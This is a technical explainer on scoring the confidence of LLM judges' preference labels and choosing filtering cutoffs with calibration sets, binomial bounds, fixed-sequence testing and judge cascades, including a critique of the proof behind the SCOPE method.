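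The result may depend on the prompt. Badshah and colleagues asked for a verdict and a number with no reasoning. Landesberg asked for the probability that answer A was better than answer B and got more useful replies. A won 76% of the time where this probability averaged 0.88, and 12% of the time where it averaged 0.17. The stated probabilities differed from the observed win rates by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. Values in the middle were less reliable, and A won only 46% of the pairs where its stated probability was about 0.69.

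Overconfidence can go undetected on easy benchmarks. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found that the stated confidence of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.22 on human preferences but only 0.02 on RewardBench. They attribute such differences to accuracy. When a judge is nearly always right, high confidence is nearly always justified, so a low ECE on an easy benchmark is little evidence of good calibration on harder pairs.

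Newer models have not clearly solved the problem, although the evidence comes from models answering questions rather than judging. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than an open model with 32 billion parameters, but its stated confidence had about twice the calibration error (0.248 against 0.125).

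### Swapping the responses

Swapping the order of the responses reveals some errors that a judge makes with high confidence. The developer runs the judge once in each order and trusts the label only if the same response wins both times. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this check when GPT-4o-mini compared text descriptions of robot movements. Discarding the verdicts that changed with the order raised label accuracy from 58.2% to 64.8%.

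This agreement check treats all surviving labels alike, so a developer who needs higher precision cannot make it stricter. Like shuffling, it does nothing about errors unrelated to position, such as a preference for long answers.

Bidirectional Preference Entropy (BPE), which Badshah and colleagues introduced in *SCOPE*, uses the same two calls but keeps the probabilities. Let $p_{\text{fwd}}$ be the judge's probability that response 1 is better when response 1 comes first, and $p_{\text{rev}}$ its probability for the same response when that response comes second. The score is the entropy of their average:

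$$\bar p = \frac{p_{\text{fwd}} + p_{\text{rev}}}{2}, \qquad s = -\big[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\big]$$

Entropy measures uncertainty, so low values are good. It is highest, at $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when the average is 0.5, and it falls to 0 as the average approaches 0 or 1. Three invented pairs show how the scores differ:

| Pair | Response 1 shown first | Response 1 shown second | Same winner? | Average | BPE |
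|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.25 | No | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.78 | Yes | 0.79 | 0.51 |

When response 1 is shown first, token probability ranks A and B above C. The agreement check rejects A but does not rank B against C. BPE ranks C first because the judge's preference on C hardly depends on the order of the responses.

BPE's ranking depends entirely on the averaging, since ranking pairs by how far the average lies from 0.5 gives exactly the same order as ranking them by entropy. Lee and colleagues had already used the same average to make soft labels. Like the agreement check, BPE misses errors unrelated to position. If a judge's probabilities are always close to 0 or 1, the average can only be near 0, 0.5 or 1, and BPE becomes little more than an agreement check.

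Badshah and colleagues compared the four scores on 2,000 pairs from each benchmark. Their results for Qwen2.5-14B were as follows:

| Score | MT-Bench (ECE / AUROC) | RewardBench (ECE / AUROC) | Chatbot Arena (ECE / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.114 / 0.450 | 0.090 / 0.502 | 0.114 / 0.476 |
| Token probability | 0.234 / 0.704 | 0.140 / 0.739 | 0.207 / 0.697 |
| Agreement after swapping | 0.204 / 0.679 | 0.113 / 0.704 | 0.177 / 0.680 |
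| BPE | 0.174 / 0.777 | 0.103 / 0.809 | 0.169 / 0.744 |

On MT-Bench, the area under the precision–recall curve (roughly the average precision over all levels of recall) rose from 0.851 with token probability to 0.932 with BPE. Part of the improvement came from better labels, since averaging over both orders also changed some verdicts and raised the judge's accuracy from 75.2% to 76.6%.

Qwen2.5-14B also gained the most from BPE of any judge. With Llama-3.1-70B, BPE improved on the AUROC of token probability by less than 0.01 on every benchmark. With Skywork-Critic, a smaller Llama model fine-tuned to compare responses, token probability ranked labels slightly better than BPE on two of the three benchmarks. Whether the second call is worth making therefore depends on how strongly the order of the responses affects the judge, which a developer can check on a small sample.

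### Simulated Annotators

Simulated Annotators, a method from Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, varies the examples in the prompt instead of the order of the responses. The developer collects a few preference labels from each of several people. The judge then labels the new pair once per person, each time with that person's labels as worked examples. The confidence is the average probability of the winning response:

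$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, E_j)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with its two responses, $y$ is the response chosen as better, $N$ is the number of people, and $E_j$ is the set of examples from person $j$. If five prompts assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 to response 1, the confidence is 0.70. If people's tastes differ on a pair, the prompts should produce more disagreement and so a lower score.

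Jung and colleagues used five people with five examples each. They tested GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval (a set of answers to everyday instructions) and TL;DR (a set of Reddit summaries). As a control, they ran the method with randomly labelled examples.

| Score | AlpacaEval (ECE / AUROC) | TL;DR (ECE / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 / 0.642 | 0.196 / 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 / 0.550 | 0.194 / 0.548 |
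| Five prompts with random labels | 0.113 / 0.705 | 0.079 / 0.734 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.095 / 0.723 | 0.039 / 0.755 |

The method cut ECE by more than half on both datasets, but imitating real people accounts for only part of this reduction. In the control on AlpacaEval, random labels produced 85% of the improvement in ECE and 78% of the improvement in AUROC, so most of the benefit there came from averaging over different prompts. On the summaries, random labels barely improved the ranking, and real labels improved it more.

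The method requires five judge calls with long prompts for every pair, plus the human examples. The ranking can also fail. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that, with Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, raising the cutoff on this score did not consistently raise agreement with people. This is a serious fault in a filter, because a stricter cutoff then discards data without improving precision.

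*SCOPE* reports a much lower AUROC for Simulated Annotators than for BPE (0.600 against 0.777 for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench). The comparison is not quite fair to the older method, because Badshah and colleagues counted the votes of the five simulated people, while Jung and colleagues averaged their probabilities. Five votes on two responses can only split 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0, so there are only three possible scores and many pairs get the same score.

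Asking the judge the same question several times did worse still. *SCOPE* sampled five verdicts per question from each of two Qwen judges. The share of votes for the winner had an AUROC of 0.5 or lower in five of six tests, although the majority verdict was more accurate than a single one.

### Reward gaps and votes by several reward models

A reward model can check labels it did not produce. It scores both responses, and the developer subtracts the labelled loser's score from the labelled winner's. A large positive reward gap supports the label, and a negative one contradicts it.

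This score works only if the reward model's errors differ from the judge's. A reward model trained on the same labels may have memorised the wrong ones and give them large positive gaps. Even if it hasn't, it will have learned the judge's systematic preferences, such as a preference for longer responses, and will confirm the labels those preferences produced. A reward model trained on human labels, or on labels from an unrelated judge, provides a more independent check.

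Errors are rarer when the two answers differ more in quality. Landesberg looked at pairs whose answers GPT-5 had scored equally when rating them separately. When GPT-5 then compared the two answers directly, it was right 66% of the time if their reference scores were close and 94% if they were far apart. But the gap is useful only if it is measured well. GPT-5's separate ratings took only about 20 distinct values, and the difference between two answers' ratings had a correlation of just 0.06 with whether its choice was correct. Reward models produce finer scores, so they have fewer ties, but finer scores are not necessarily more accurate.

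Using several reward models reduces dependence on any one of them. Each votes for the response it scores higher, and the confidence score is the share of votes that agree with the judge's label. If the judge and three reward models are each right on 75% of pairs and their errors are independent, then by Bayes' rule a label that all three models support is correct 98.8% of the time. This falls to 90% with two supporting votes, 50% with one, and 10% with none.

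Independence is a strong assumption, since reward models often share training data or a base model. If all three models made exactly the same errors, they would amount to one model, and a label with unanimous support would be correct 90% of the time instead of 98.8%. If they also shared the judge's errors, their agreement would add no information. Counting votes is also coarse, since three models give only four possible totals. Adding up the gaps breaks the ties, but a model with a wide range of scores can then outweigh the others unless the developer first puts all the models' scores on a common scale.

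Vote shares are also poor estimates of accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combined votes from several language-model judges and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 for the raw majority vote. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, a cutoff of 0.9 kept only 15% of items before the scores were recalibrated and 99.9% afterward. A cutoff of 0.9 on a raw vote share therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of accuracy.

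### Learning to rank labels

All the scores so far follow a fixed procedure. With enough trusted labels, a developer can instead train a small model to rank verdicts by how likely they are to be correct.

Jin and colleagues begin with the examples used for Simulated Annotators. They prompt the judge with different subsets of each person's examples and collect the resulting probabilities in a list, $s$. A small neural network then turns the list into a single confidence, $C_\theta(s)$. It trains on pairs of verdicts in which verdict $i$ agreed with people and verdict $j$ did not:

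$$\min_{\theta,\,\gamma}\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\log\!\Big(1+e^{-\left(C_\theta(s_i)-C_\theta(s_j)-\gamma\right)/0.1}\Big) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert}{\gamma}$$

The first term is small when the correct verdict scores higher than the wrong one by more than a margin γ. A wide margin makes the ranking more likely to hold on new data, but noisy verdicts may be impossible to separate that far. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises narrow margins and large network weights $\theta$. Training adjusts γ along with the network, so the margin adapts to the judge and the dataset. The researchers also prove a bound on how often the network misranks new pairs. The bound has the same two parts, the ranking errors on the training data and a penalty that shrinks as the margin widens.

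For Qwen2.5-72B, they report these AUROCs on AlpacaEval, TL;DR, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of dialogues:

| Score | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.599 | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.627 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.610 | 0.647 | 0.751 | 0.631 |
| Trained network, no adaptive margin | 0.659 | 0.658 | 0.761 | 0.658 |
| Trained network, adaptive margin | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.784 | 0.702 |

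The adaptive margin was best on every dataset, and on three of the four it contributed more than the switch to a trained network. However, the researchers used about 3,000 training examples per dataset for this ranking, while the fixed scores need no training. The method as described also calls the judge once per subset of examples for each pair. Five people with five examples each give 155 possible subsets, so a pool of 100,000 pairs would need 15.5 million calls.

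Radharapu and colleagues offer a learned score that takes less compute but requires access to the judge's internal activations. They train a linear probe, a simple regression on the activations at the judge's last token, to predict whether the verdict is correct, with no extra judge calls. On human preferences, the probe cut the ECE of a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge from 0.121 with stated confidence to 0.047. On RewardBench, the probe was too cautious, and its ECE was higher than that of stated confidence for all eight judges. The most confident verdicts were more accurate with the probe than with stated confidence, but there were fewer of them.

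The judges in these comparisons are old. GPT-4-turbo dates from 2023, and the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models from 2024. Landesberg's GPT-5 results are more recent, but they cover only 490 pairs and don't include BPE or Simulated Annotators. The scores may well rank differently for a 2026 judge that reasons at length and has little position bias. Comparing the scores' AUROCs on a few hundred pairs with trusted labels is a better guide than any of the tables above.

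### How preference training affects confidence

Preference training can make a model's probabilities less informative. The loss in ordinary supervised training is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs. But DPO's loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens, so it pushes the model towards extreme probabilities even when the evidence is weak. Reinforcement learning also pushes the model towards whichever answer earns the most reward, however small its advantage.

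Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. They trained it further with three different methods, each on the same seven question-answering and classification tasks.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
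| Supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO and GRPO both made confidence less reliable, but their averages only partly support this. ECE improved under both methods, though the researchers attribute this to higher accuracy rather than better confidence. The ranking got worse only under DPO, most of all on mathematical word problems, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The advantage of supervised training is clearer, since it improved both measures considerably.

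None of the tasks involved judging preference pairs, so the size of the effect on a judge is unknown. The effect matters most to developers who use each newly trained model to label the next round of data. The new model may be a more accurate judge but worse at ranking its own labels by how likely they are to be correct, so a confidence score that worked in one round needs to be retested in the next.

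## Setting the cutoff from a target accuracy

A confidence score ranks the labels, and the developer then has to choose the cutoff below which to discard them. A reliable way is to set a target accuracy, then use a sample of pairs with trusted labels to find the cutoff that meets it. Let α be the largest error rate the developer will accept among the kept labels, so a 90% target means α = 0.1.

### Why a cutoff of 0.9 does not give 90% accuracy

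A common shortcut for setting the cutoff without trusted labels fails because most judges are overconfident. The developer keeps every label to which the judge gives a probability above 0.9 and expects at least 90% of them to be correct. Badshah and colleagues tested this with the token probabilities of four judges, and the table shows the error rate before and after filtering.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
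|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% → 25.1% | 24.3% → 21.1% | 24.9% → 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% → 23.1% | 15.0% → 14.0% | 22.1% → 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% → 20.0% | 12.0% → 10.3% | 21.9% → 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% → 18.4% | 13.4% → 9.4% | 19.8% → 14.5% |

Only Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench got below 10%. The shortcut kept 81–97% of the pairs because the judges gave most of their verdicts, right or wrong, a probability above 0.9.

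Raising the cutoff to another fixed number doesn't solve the problem, since a cutoff of 0.9 left 9% errors in one case and 25% in another. The error rate at a given cutoff depends on the prompt as well as the judge and the task. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5's token probabilities were much more overconfident than the probabilities it stated in words.

Even with a perfectly calibrated judge, the shortcut gives the wrong cutoff. A confidence of 0.9 is the accuracy of pairs at the cutoff, but the target is the average accuracy of all the pairs kept. Suppose the judge's confidences for the four bands in the example pool were accurate, at 0.96, 0.88, 0.75 and 0.60. The shortcut would keep only the highest band, for 96% precision at 10% coverage, while keeping the top two bands would give 90% precision at 40% coverage.

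Fixed rules do better on some other tasks. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested language models on extracting data from text, answering factual questions and classifying. Heuristic rules for withholding answers missed the target in 7.5–12.5% of settings. A developer without trusted labels cannot tell whether a rule misses the target in a given setting.

### Finding the cutoff on a calibration set

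The alternative is to measure precision directly:

1. Draw a random sample from the pool and obtain trusted labels for it, preferably the majority choice of several people. This is the calibration set.
2. Compute the confidence score of each sampled pair and mark whether the judge's label matches the trusted one.
3. Sort the sample by confidence, highest first.
4. Go down the list with a running count of pairs and errors. At each possible cutoff, the measured precision is one minus errors divided by pairs.
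5. Take the loosest cutoff at which the measured precision meets the target, and apply it to the whole pool.

The procedure works even with a badly calibrated score, but the developer has to choose the score before using the calibration set, because a score trained or selected on that set will look better there than on the rest of the pool.

Suppose a developer draws 500 pairs from the example pool and the sample happens to mirror the pool exactly:

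| Bands kept | Calibration pairs | Errors | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 50 | 2 | 96% |
| Highest and high | 200 | 20 | 90% |
| All but low | 300 | 45 | 85% |
| All | 500 | 125 | 75% |

For a 90% target, the procedure picks the second row and keeps 40% of the pool.

Some of the pool has to go whatever the score. If a fraction μ of all labels is wrong and a perfect filter discards a share $d$ of the pool, all of it wrong labels, the error rate of the rest is $(\mu-d)/(1-d)$. Setting this equal to α gives the smallest share that any filter must discard:

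$$d_{\min} = \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Kotte recommends computing this figure before any calibration, since a larger calibration set cannot lower it. In the example pool it is 0.15/0.9, or about 17%. The actual filter discards 60%, so most of the loss comes from imperfect ranking. When μ is below α, no filter is needed. This would be true of the frontier judges that erred on 8% of RewardBench pairs, but not of the same judges on PKU-SafeRLHF, where they erred on 29%.

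### Why the measured precision is too optimistic

A sample's error rate can differ from the pool's. If the true error rate at some cutoff is just above 10%, a sample of 200 accepted pairs has a 56% chance of containing 20 errors or fewer, in which case the developer would accept a cutoff that is slightly too loose. At a true error rate of 12%, the chance is still 23%.

Searching for a cutoff makes this worse. The search tries many cutoffs and takes the loosest one that passes, which favours cutoffs where the sample happened to contain fewer errors than expected. Badshah and colleagues tested the plain estimate with 1,000 calibration pairs and a 10% limit. The average error rate exceeded the limit for all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark, ranging from 10.1% to 12.4%, though most were only slightly above it.

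The average excess is small, but individual runs often miss the target. Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of each of three datasets, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. The kept labels met the target in only 47.5%, 54.4% and 56.5% of runs.

Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026), in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, describe the same problem in a system that sorts documents with a smaller model and sends doubtful ones to a larger one. The measured error rate was lower than the true rate where few labels were available. They also found that the usual remedy, a worst-case safety margin at every confidence level, sent many more documents to the larger model than necessary. The two corrections below differ in how large a margin they require.

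### An exact upper bound on the error rate

The first correction replaces the measured error rate with the highest true error rate that is still plausible given the sample. Suppose a cutoff keeps $k$ calibration pairs, of which $m$ have wrong labels. If the true error rate is $R$, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in $k$ tosses of a biased coin. The upper bound is

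$$\hat R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(k,R)\le m)\ge\delta\}$$

where δ is the risk of a wrong conclusion that the developer is willing to run, often 0.1. In words, $\hat R^{+}$ is the largest error rate at which a sample this good would still occur with probability δ or more. The cutoff passes if $\hat R^{+}\le\alpha$. A simpler way to check is to assume a true error rate of exactly α and compute the probability of seeing $m$ errors or fewer. The cutoff passes if that probability is at most δ.

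With 200 accepted pairs and α = δ = 0.1, the expected number of errors at the limit is 20. The probability of 14 or fewer errors is 0.093, and the probability of 15 or fewer is 0.143. Only the first is below 0.1, so the bound allows up to 14 errors, a measured error rate of 7%. The bound is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly. Hoeffding's bound, which is cruder, would allow only 2 errors in the version Kotte uses as a baseline.

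This bound holds for one cutoff chosen in advance, but the developer wants to try many. If 200 cutoffs each have a 10% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does can be much higher than 10%. Dividing δ by the number of cutoffs keeps that chance to at most δ, but with 200 cutoffs it would reduce the allowance from 14 errors to 7.

Fixed-sequence testing, which Jung and colleagues use in *Trust or Escalate*, avoids this cost. The developer fixes the order of the tests in advance, from the strictest cutoff to the loosest, and stops at the first failure. The chosen cutoff is the last one that passed:

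$$\hat\lambda = \inf\{\lambda : \hat R^{+}(\lambda')\le\alpha \text{ for all } \lambda'\ge\lambda\}$$

There is no need to divide δ among the cutoffs. The search can end on a cutoff that is too loose only if it accepts the first one in the sequence whose true error rate exceeds α. This happens with probability at most δ, however many cutoffs follow.

As Kotte points out, the argument just given doesn't assume that precision rises steadily with confidence. Jin and colleagues object that the method relies on this assumption, which they show does not always hold, and Jung and colleagues themselves describe the error rate as nearly monotonic. But if precision dips at some strict cutoff and recovers later, the search stops early, so the developer loses data and the guarantee still holds. The written proof in *Trust or Escalate* covers only a cutoff fixed in advance, so the stopping argument is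 needed to complete it.

The search should start at a cutoff that keeps enough calibration pairs to pass. With α = δ = 0.1, a cutoff that keeps fewer than 22 pairs fails even if all of them are correct, because 21 correct labels in a row occur with probability 0.11 at a 10% error rate, which is above δ. A search that starts at a confidence of 0.999 with only ten pairs above it would therefore stop immediately. The developer should set a minimum number of pairs before looking at which labels are wrong. A developer who runs the search with several confidence scores and keeps the best result should also divide δ by the number of scores.

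### Using several judges in turn

Jung and colleagues combine this search with a cascade of judges, which they call Cascaded Selective Evaluation. A cheap judge labels every pair first. If its confidence is above its cutoff, the label stands. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge with its own cutoff, and so on. If the last judge is also unsure, the pair receives no label.

The developer calibrates the judges in the same order. The first cutoff comes from the full calibration set, and each later one only from the calibration pairs that every earlier judge passed on to the next judge. Each judge must meet the same α, but with δ divided by the number of judges. The combined error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it cannot exceed the worst of them. The chance that any judge exceeds α is at most δ, the sum of the limits for the individual judges.

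With three judges and δ = 0.1, each test runs at 0.033, and 200 accepted pairs may contain only 12 errors instead of 14. Later judges also have fewer, harder calibration pairs left. In return, the cascade can reduce cost. On Chatbot Arena with an 80% target, a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labelled 77.6% of the pairs for about a fifth of the price of sending everything to GPT-4. A cascade without GPT-4 labelled 68.3% for an eighth of the GPT-4-only price.

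Those savings come from asking each judge once per pair. Repeating the question for the five simulated annotators described earlier raised coverage at an 85% target only from 60.9% to 63.2%, while the cost rose from 0.66 to 2.85 times that of one GPT-4 call per pair.

### SCOPE's condition

The second correction requires a much smaller margin. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, derived it for question answering, and Badshah and colleagues adapted it to preference pairs in *SCOPE*. A cutoff that keeps $k$ calibration pairs with $m$ errors is acceptable if

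$$m - \alpha k \le -1$$

The rule works like a running total. At α = 0.1, each correct label adds 0.1 and each wrong one subtracts 0.9, so a total of zero means that the measured error rate is exactly 10%. The condition requires a total of at least 1, which keeps the error rate below 10% even after adding one more wrong label from outside the sample.

With 200 accepted pairs, the condition allows 19 errors, since 181 correct labels add 18.1 and 19 wrong ones subtract 17.1. That is one fewer than the plain estimate allows and five more than the exact bound allows. The margin always equals what 1/α correct labels add, however many pairs the cutoff keeps, so it matters less as the calibration set grows.

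| Rule | Errors allowed in 200 pairs | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 10% | Chance of passing if it is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate | 20 | 56% | 23% |
| SCOPE | 19 | 47% | 16% |
| Exact bound, δ = 0.1 | 14 | 9% | 1.5% |

As the cutoff loosens, the balance can fall below 1 and later recover when a run of correct labels follows a few errors. SCOPE takes the loosest cutoff in the list that satisfies the condition, even if some stricter cutoffs fail it. If no cutoff satisfies the condition, SCOPE keeps nothing.

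### Guarantees on average and guarantees for a single run

With the exact bound at δ = 0.1, the developer has a 90% chance of drawing a calibration set that gives a cutoff with a true error rate of at most α. SCOPE's correction is designed only to keep the error rate at or below α on average, over many repetitions with new calibration sets.

The average pools all the kept pairs, so runs that keep more pairs count for more. Suppose one run keeps 900 pairs with 81 errors and another keeps 100 pairs with 19 errors. Together they have 100 errors in 1,000 pairs, which meets a 10% error limit, but the second run has an error rate of 19%.

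Error rates vary enough between runs to matter. When Badshah and colleagues applied SCOPE to Skywork-Critic, the average error rate on MT-Bench was 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the results are roughly symmetric around the average, nearly half the runs exceeded 10%. Part of the variation comes from the limited size of the test sets, so the true error rates varied somewhat less.

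Wang, Aniri and colleagues argue that confidence bounds are often too conservative, and report that their condition accepted up to 9% more correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Giving up the bound for that gain is reasonable for a developer who filters many pools and cares about the total. A guarantee about the individual pool is more useful to someone who filters only one and trains a single model on it.

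### The gap in SCOPE's proof

SCOPE's guarantee does not hold in general, even on average. The proof adds one new pair to the $n$ calibration pairs and treats all $n+1$ as interchangeable at the chosen cutoff. They are not interchangeable, because the cutoff was chosen to perform well on the calibration pairs, without using the new pair.

The standard proof for this kind of method, given by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) in *Conformal Risk Control*, avoids the difficulty by assuming that the loss is monotone, meaning that a stricter setting can never increase it. The proof compares the chosen setting with the one that all $n+1$ examples would give, since the examples are interchangeable in that calculation. The chosen setting is always at least as strict, so its loss on the new example is no higher. The paper also shows that without monotonicity the average loss can exceed the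 limit by almost any amount.

SCOPE's loss is not monotone, because a stricter cutoff can remove a correct label and the 0.1 of credit it earned. Badshah and colleagues mention that the condition can fail at one cutoff and hold at a looser one, but their proof doesn't address the consequences. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a general fix, which is to replace each loss with its highest value at any stricter setting. That doesn't work here, because correct labels would stop earning credit and no cutoff would ever pass.

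A simple example shows that the theorem itself fails, not only its proof. Suppose 12% of labels are wrong and the confidence score is random noise. Whatever the filter keeps has an expected error rate of 12%, so the only way to meet a 10% limit is to keep nothing. But the ten calibration pairs with the highest scores are all correct in 28% of runs (0.88 to the tenth power), and ten correct labels are enough to satisfy SCOPE's condition. The developer then keeps pairs with an expected error rate of 12%, and no other run has a lower rate, so the average over everything kept is also 12%. The same example contradicts the corresponding theorem in *LEC*. The exact bound still holds, because it lets such a cutoff pass in at most 10% of runs.

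With a useful score, the violation is likely to be small. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) analyses the plain estimate with the same loss and shows that the excess depends on stability, meaning how far the cutoff moves when one calibration example is removed. If the score ranks well, the measured error rate crosses the limit once and clearly, so removing one example barely moves the crossing point. For an image classifier with 1,000 calibration images, the estimated excess was 0.006, and accuracy was just below the 90% target. The paper suggests lowering α by the estimated excess before choosing the cutoff. To find the effect on the kept labels, the excess must also be divided by coverage, because it is spread over all pairs while the errors are concentrated in the kept ones. At 50% coverage, an excess of 0.006 means up to 1.2 percentage points more errors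 among the kept labels. The published result does not include this division.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that with $m$ candidate cutoffs and $n$ calibration examples, the worst-case excess is of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, and that no better rate is possible in general for this way of choosing a cutoff. Quadrupling the calibration set therefore halves the worst-case excess, while adding cutoffs barely increases it. SCOPE's rule is best understood as a good approximation for scores that rank well. A developer who needs a proven guarantee can use the exact bound with fixed-sequence testing.

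### How the methods performed

Jung and colleagues compared the shortcut, the plain estimate and their cascade on three datasets, each with its own target. They ran 1,000 random splits with up to 500 calibration pairs and δ = 0.1. The shortcut and the plain estimate used GPT-4-turbo alone. Each cell gives the coverage and the share of runs that met the target.

| Dataset and target | Shortcut | Plain estimate | Cascade |
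|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 89.6% / 42.0% | 57.7% / 47.5% | 55.7% / 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | 95.2% / 0.1% | 60.9% / 54.4% | 63.2% / 91.0% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 72.0% / 2.4% | 42.9% / 56.5% | 42.6% / 90.2% |

Each time, the cascade met the target accuracy in just over 90% of runs, as δ = 0.1 requires, with about the same coverage as the plain estimate. The extra judges recovered most of the coverage lost to the stricter test. On TL;DR, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 supplied more than half of the accepted labels.

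The 42.0% figure for TL;DR probably overstates how well the shortcut works. Elsewhere in the same study, GPT-4-turbo's overall accuracy on that dataset was at most 78.8%. At that accuracy, even a perfect filter that keeps 89.6% of the pairs can reach a precision of only 88%, so the two results may come from different samples.

Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with an 85% target and newer judges, ending with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The shortcut met the target in 0–36% of runs. The cascade with simulated annotators was less reliable than before:

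| Cascade | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-OSS-120B | 90.8% | 46.9% | 90.2% | 73.6% |
| The same, with the trained confidence score | 94.8% | 51.6% | 92.7% | 79.2% |
| Mistral-7B, Llama-3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B | 72.8% | 37.0% | 74.0% | 59.0% |
| The same, with the trained confidence score | 82.1% | 42.8% | 77.9% | 64.3% |

They attribute the shortfall to scores that don't rise steadily with accuracy, and their trained score did help in every case. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a search that stops at the first failure should succeed in about 90% of runs even with a poor score. Random variation in the test sets might explain a few points of the gap, but not a success rate of 37%. The implementation may have continued past failures, or the calibration and test pairs may have differed. Until someone finds the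 cause, a developer should check the kept labels against a second trusted sample instead of relying on the theorem alone.

Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE with a 10% error limit on the same judges as in the first table. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B's error rate was 25.1% under the shortcut and 9.7% under SCOPE, while its coverage fell from 0.907 to 0.246. Llama-3.1-70B's error rate fell from 18.4% to 9.8%, and its coverage from 0.809 to 0.543. Across all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark, SCOPE's average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so the gap in the proof did no visible harm with these scores.

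SCOPE lost coverage mostly because its score ranked the pairs imperfectly. Without filtering, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on about 26% of MT-Bench pairs when the researchers averaged over both orders of the responses. A score that ranked every correct label above every wrong one would have met the target by discarding 18% of the pairs, but SCOPE discarded 75%. On RewardBench, where Qwen2.5-32B already had close to 90% accuracy, SCOPE kept 98%.

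In the comparison, the two methods also used different scores. SCOPE used BPE, which averages over both orders, while the plain estimate used token probability. This is why SCOPE kept more pairs in ten of the twelve cases, including 24.6% against 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench. With the same score, SCOPE could not have kept more pairs than the plain estimate, because any cutoff that satisfies SCOPE's condition also satisfies the plain one.

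A similar problem affects the comparison with *Trust or Escalate*, which kept 17–23% of MT-Bench pairs while SCOPE kept 25–54%. Badshah and colleagues again counted the five simulated annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities, which left at most three cutoffs to search.

### How many calibration labels are needed

The number that matters is how many calibration pairs lie above the cutoff, not how many the developer labels in total. At 40% coverage, 500 labels provide 200 pairs above the cutoff. At 10% coverage, they provide only 50. For a 90% target, the two rules allow the following numbers of errors:

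| Pairs above the cutoff | Exact bound, δ = 0.1 | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 (2.0%) | 4 (8.0%) |
| 100 | 5 (5.0%) | 9 (9.0%) |
| 200 | 14 (7.0%) | 19 (9.5%) |
| 400 | 31 (7.8%) | 39 (9.8%) |
| 1,000 | 87 (8.7%) | 99 (9.9%) |

Higher targets need more labels even if the judge makes no mistakes. With no errors above the cutoff, the exact bound requires 22 pairs for a 90% target, 45 for 95% and 230 for 99%. SCOPE requires 10, 20 and 100 respectively. If only the most confident 10% of the pool is good enough for a 99% target, the exact bound requires at least 2,300 calibration labels, and a single error raises that number.

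A small calibration set reduces coverage most when precision declines slowly around the target, as it does in the example pool. The highest coverage that actually meets the target in that pool is 40%. The example assumes that each calibration set mirrors the pool, that errors are spread evenly within each band, and that the search starts with the whole highest band.

| Calibration labels | Coverage with the exact bound | Coverage with SCOPE |
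|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 30% |
| 2,000 | about 20% | 37.5% |
| 10,000 | about 29% | 39.5% |

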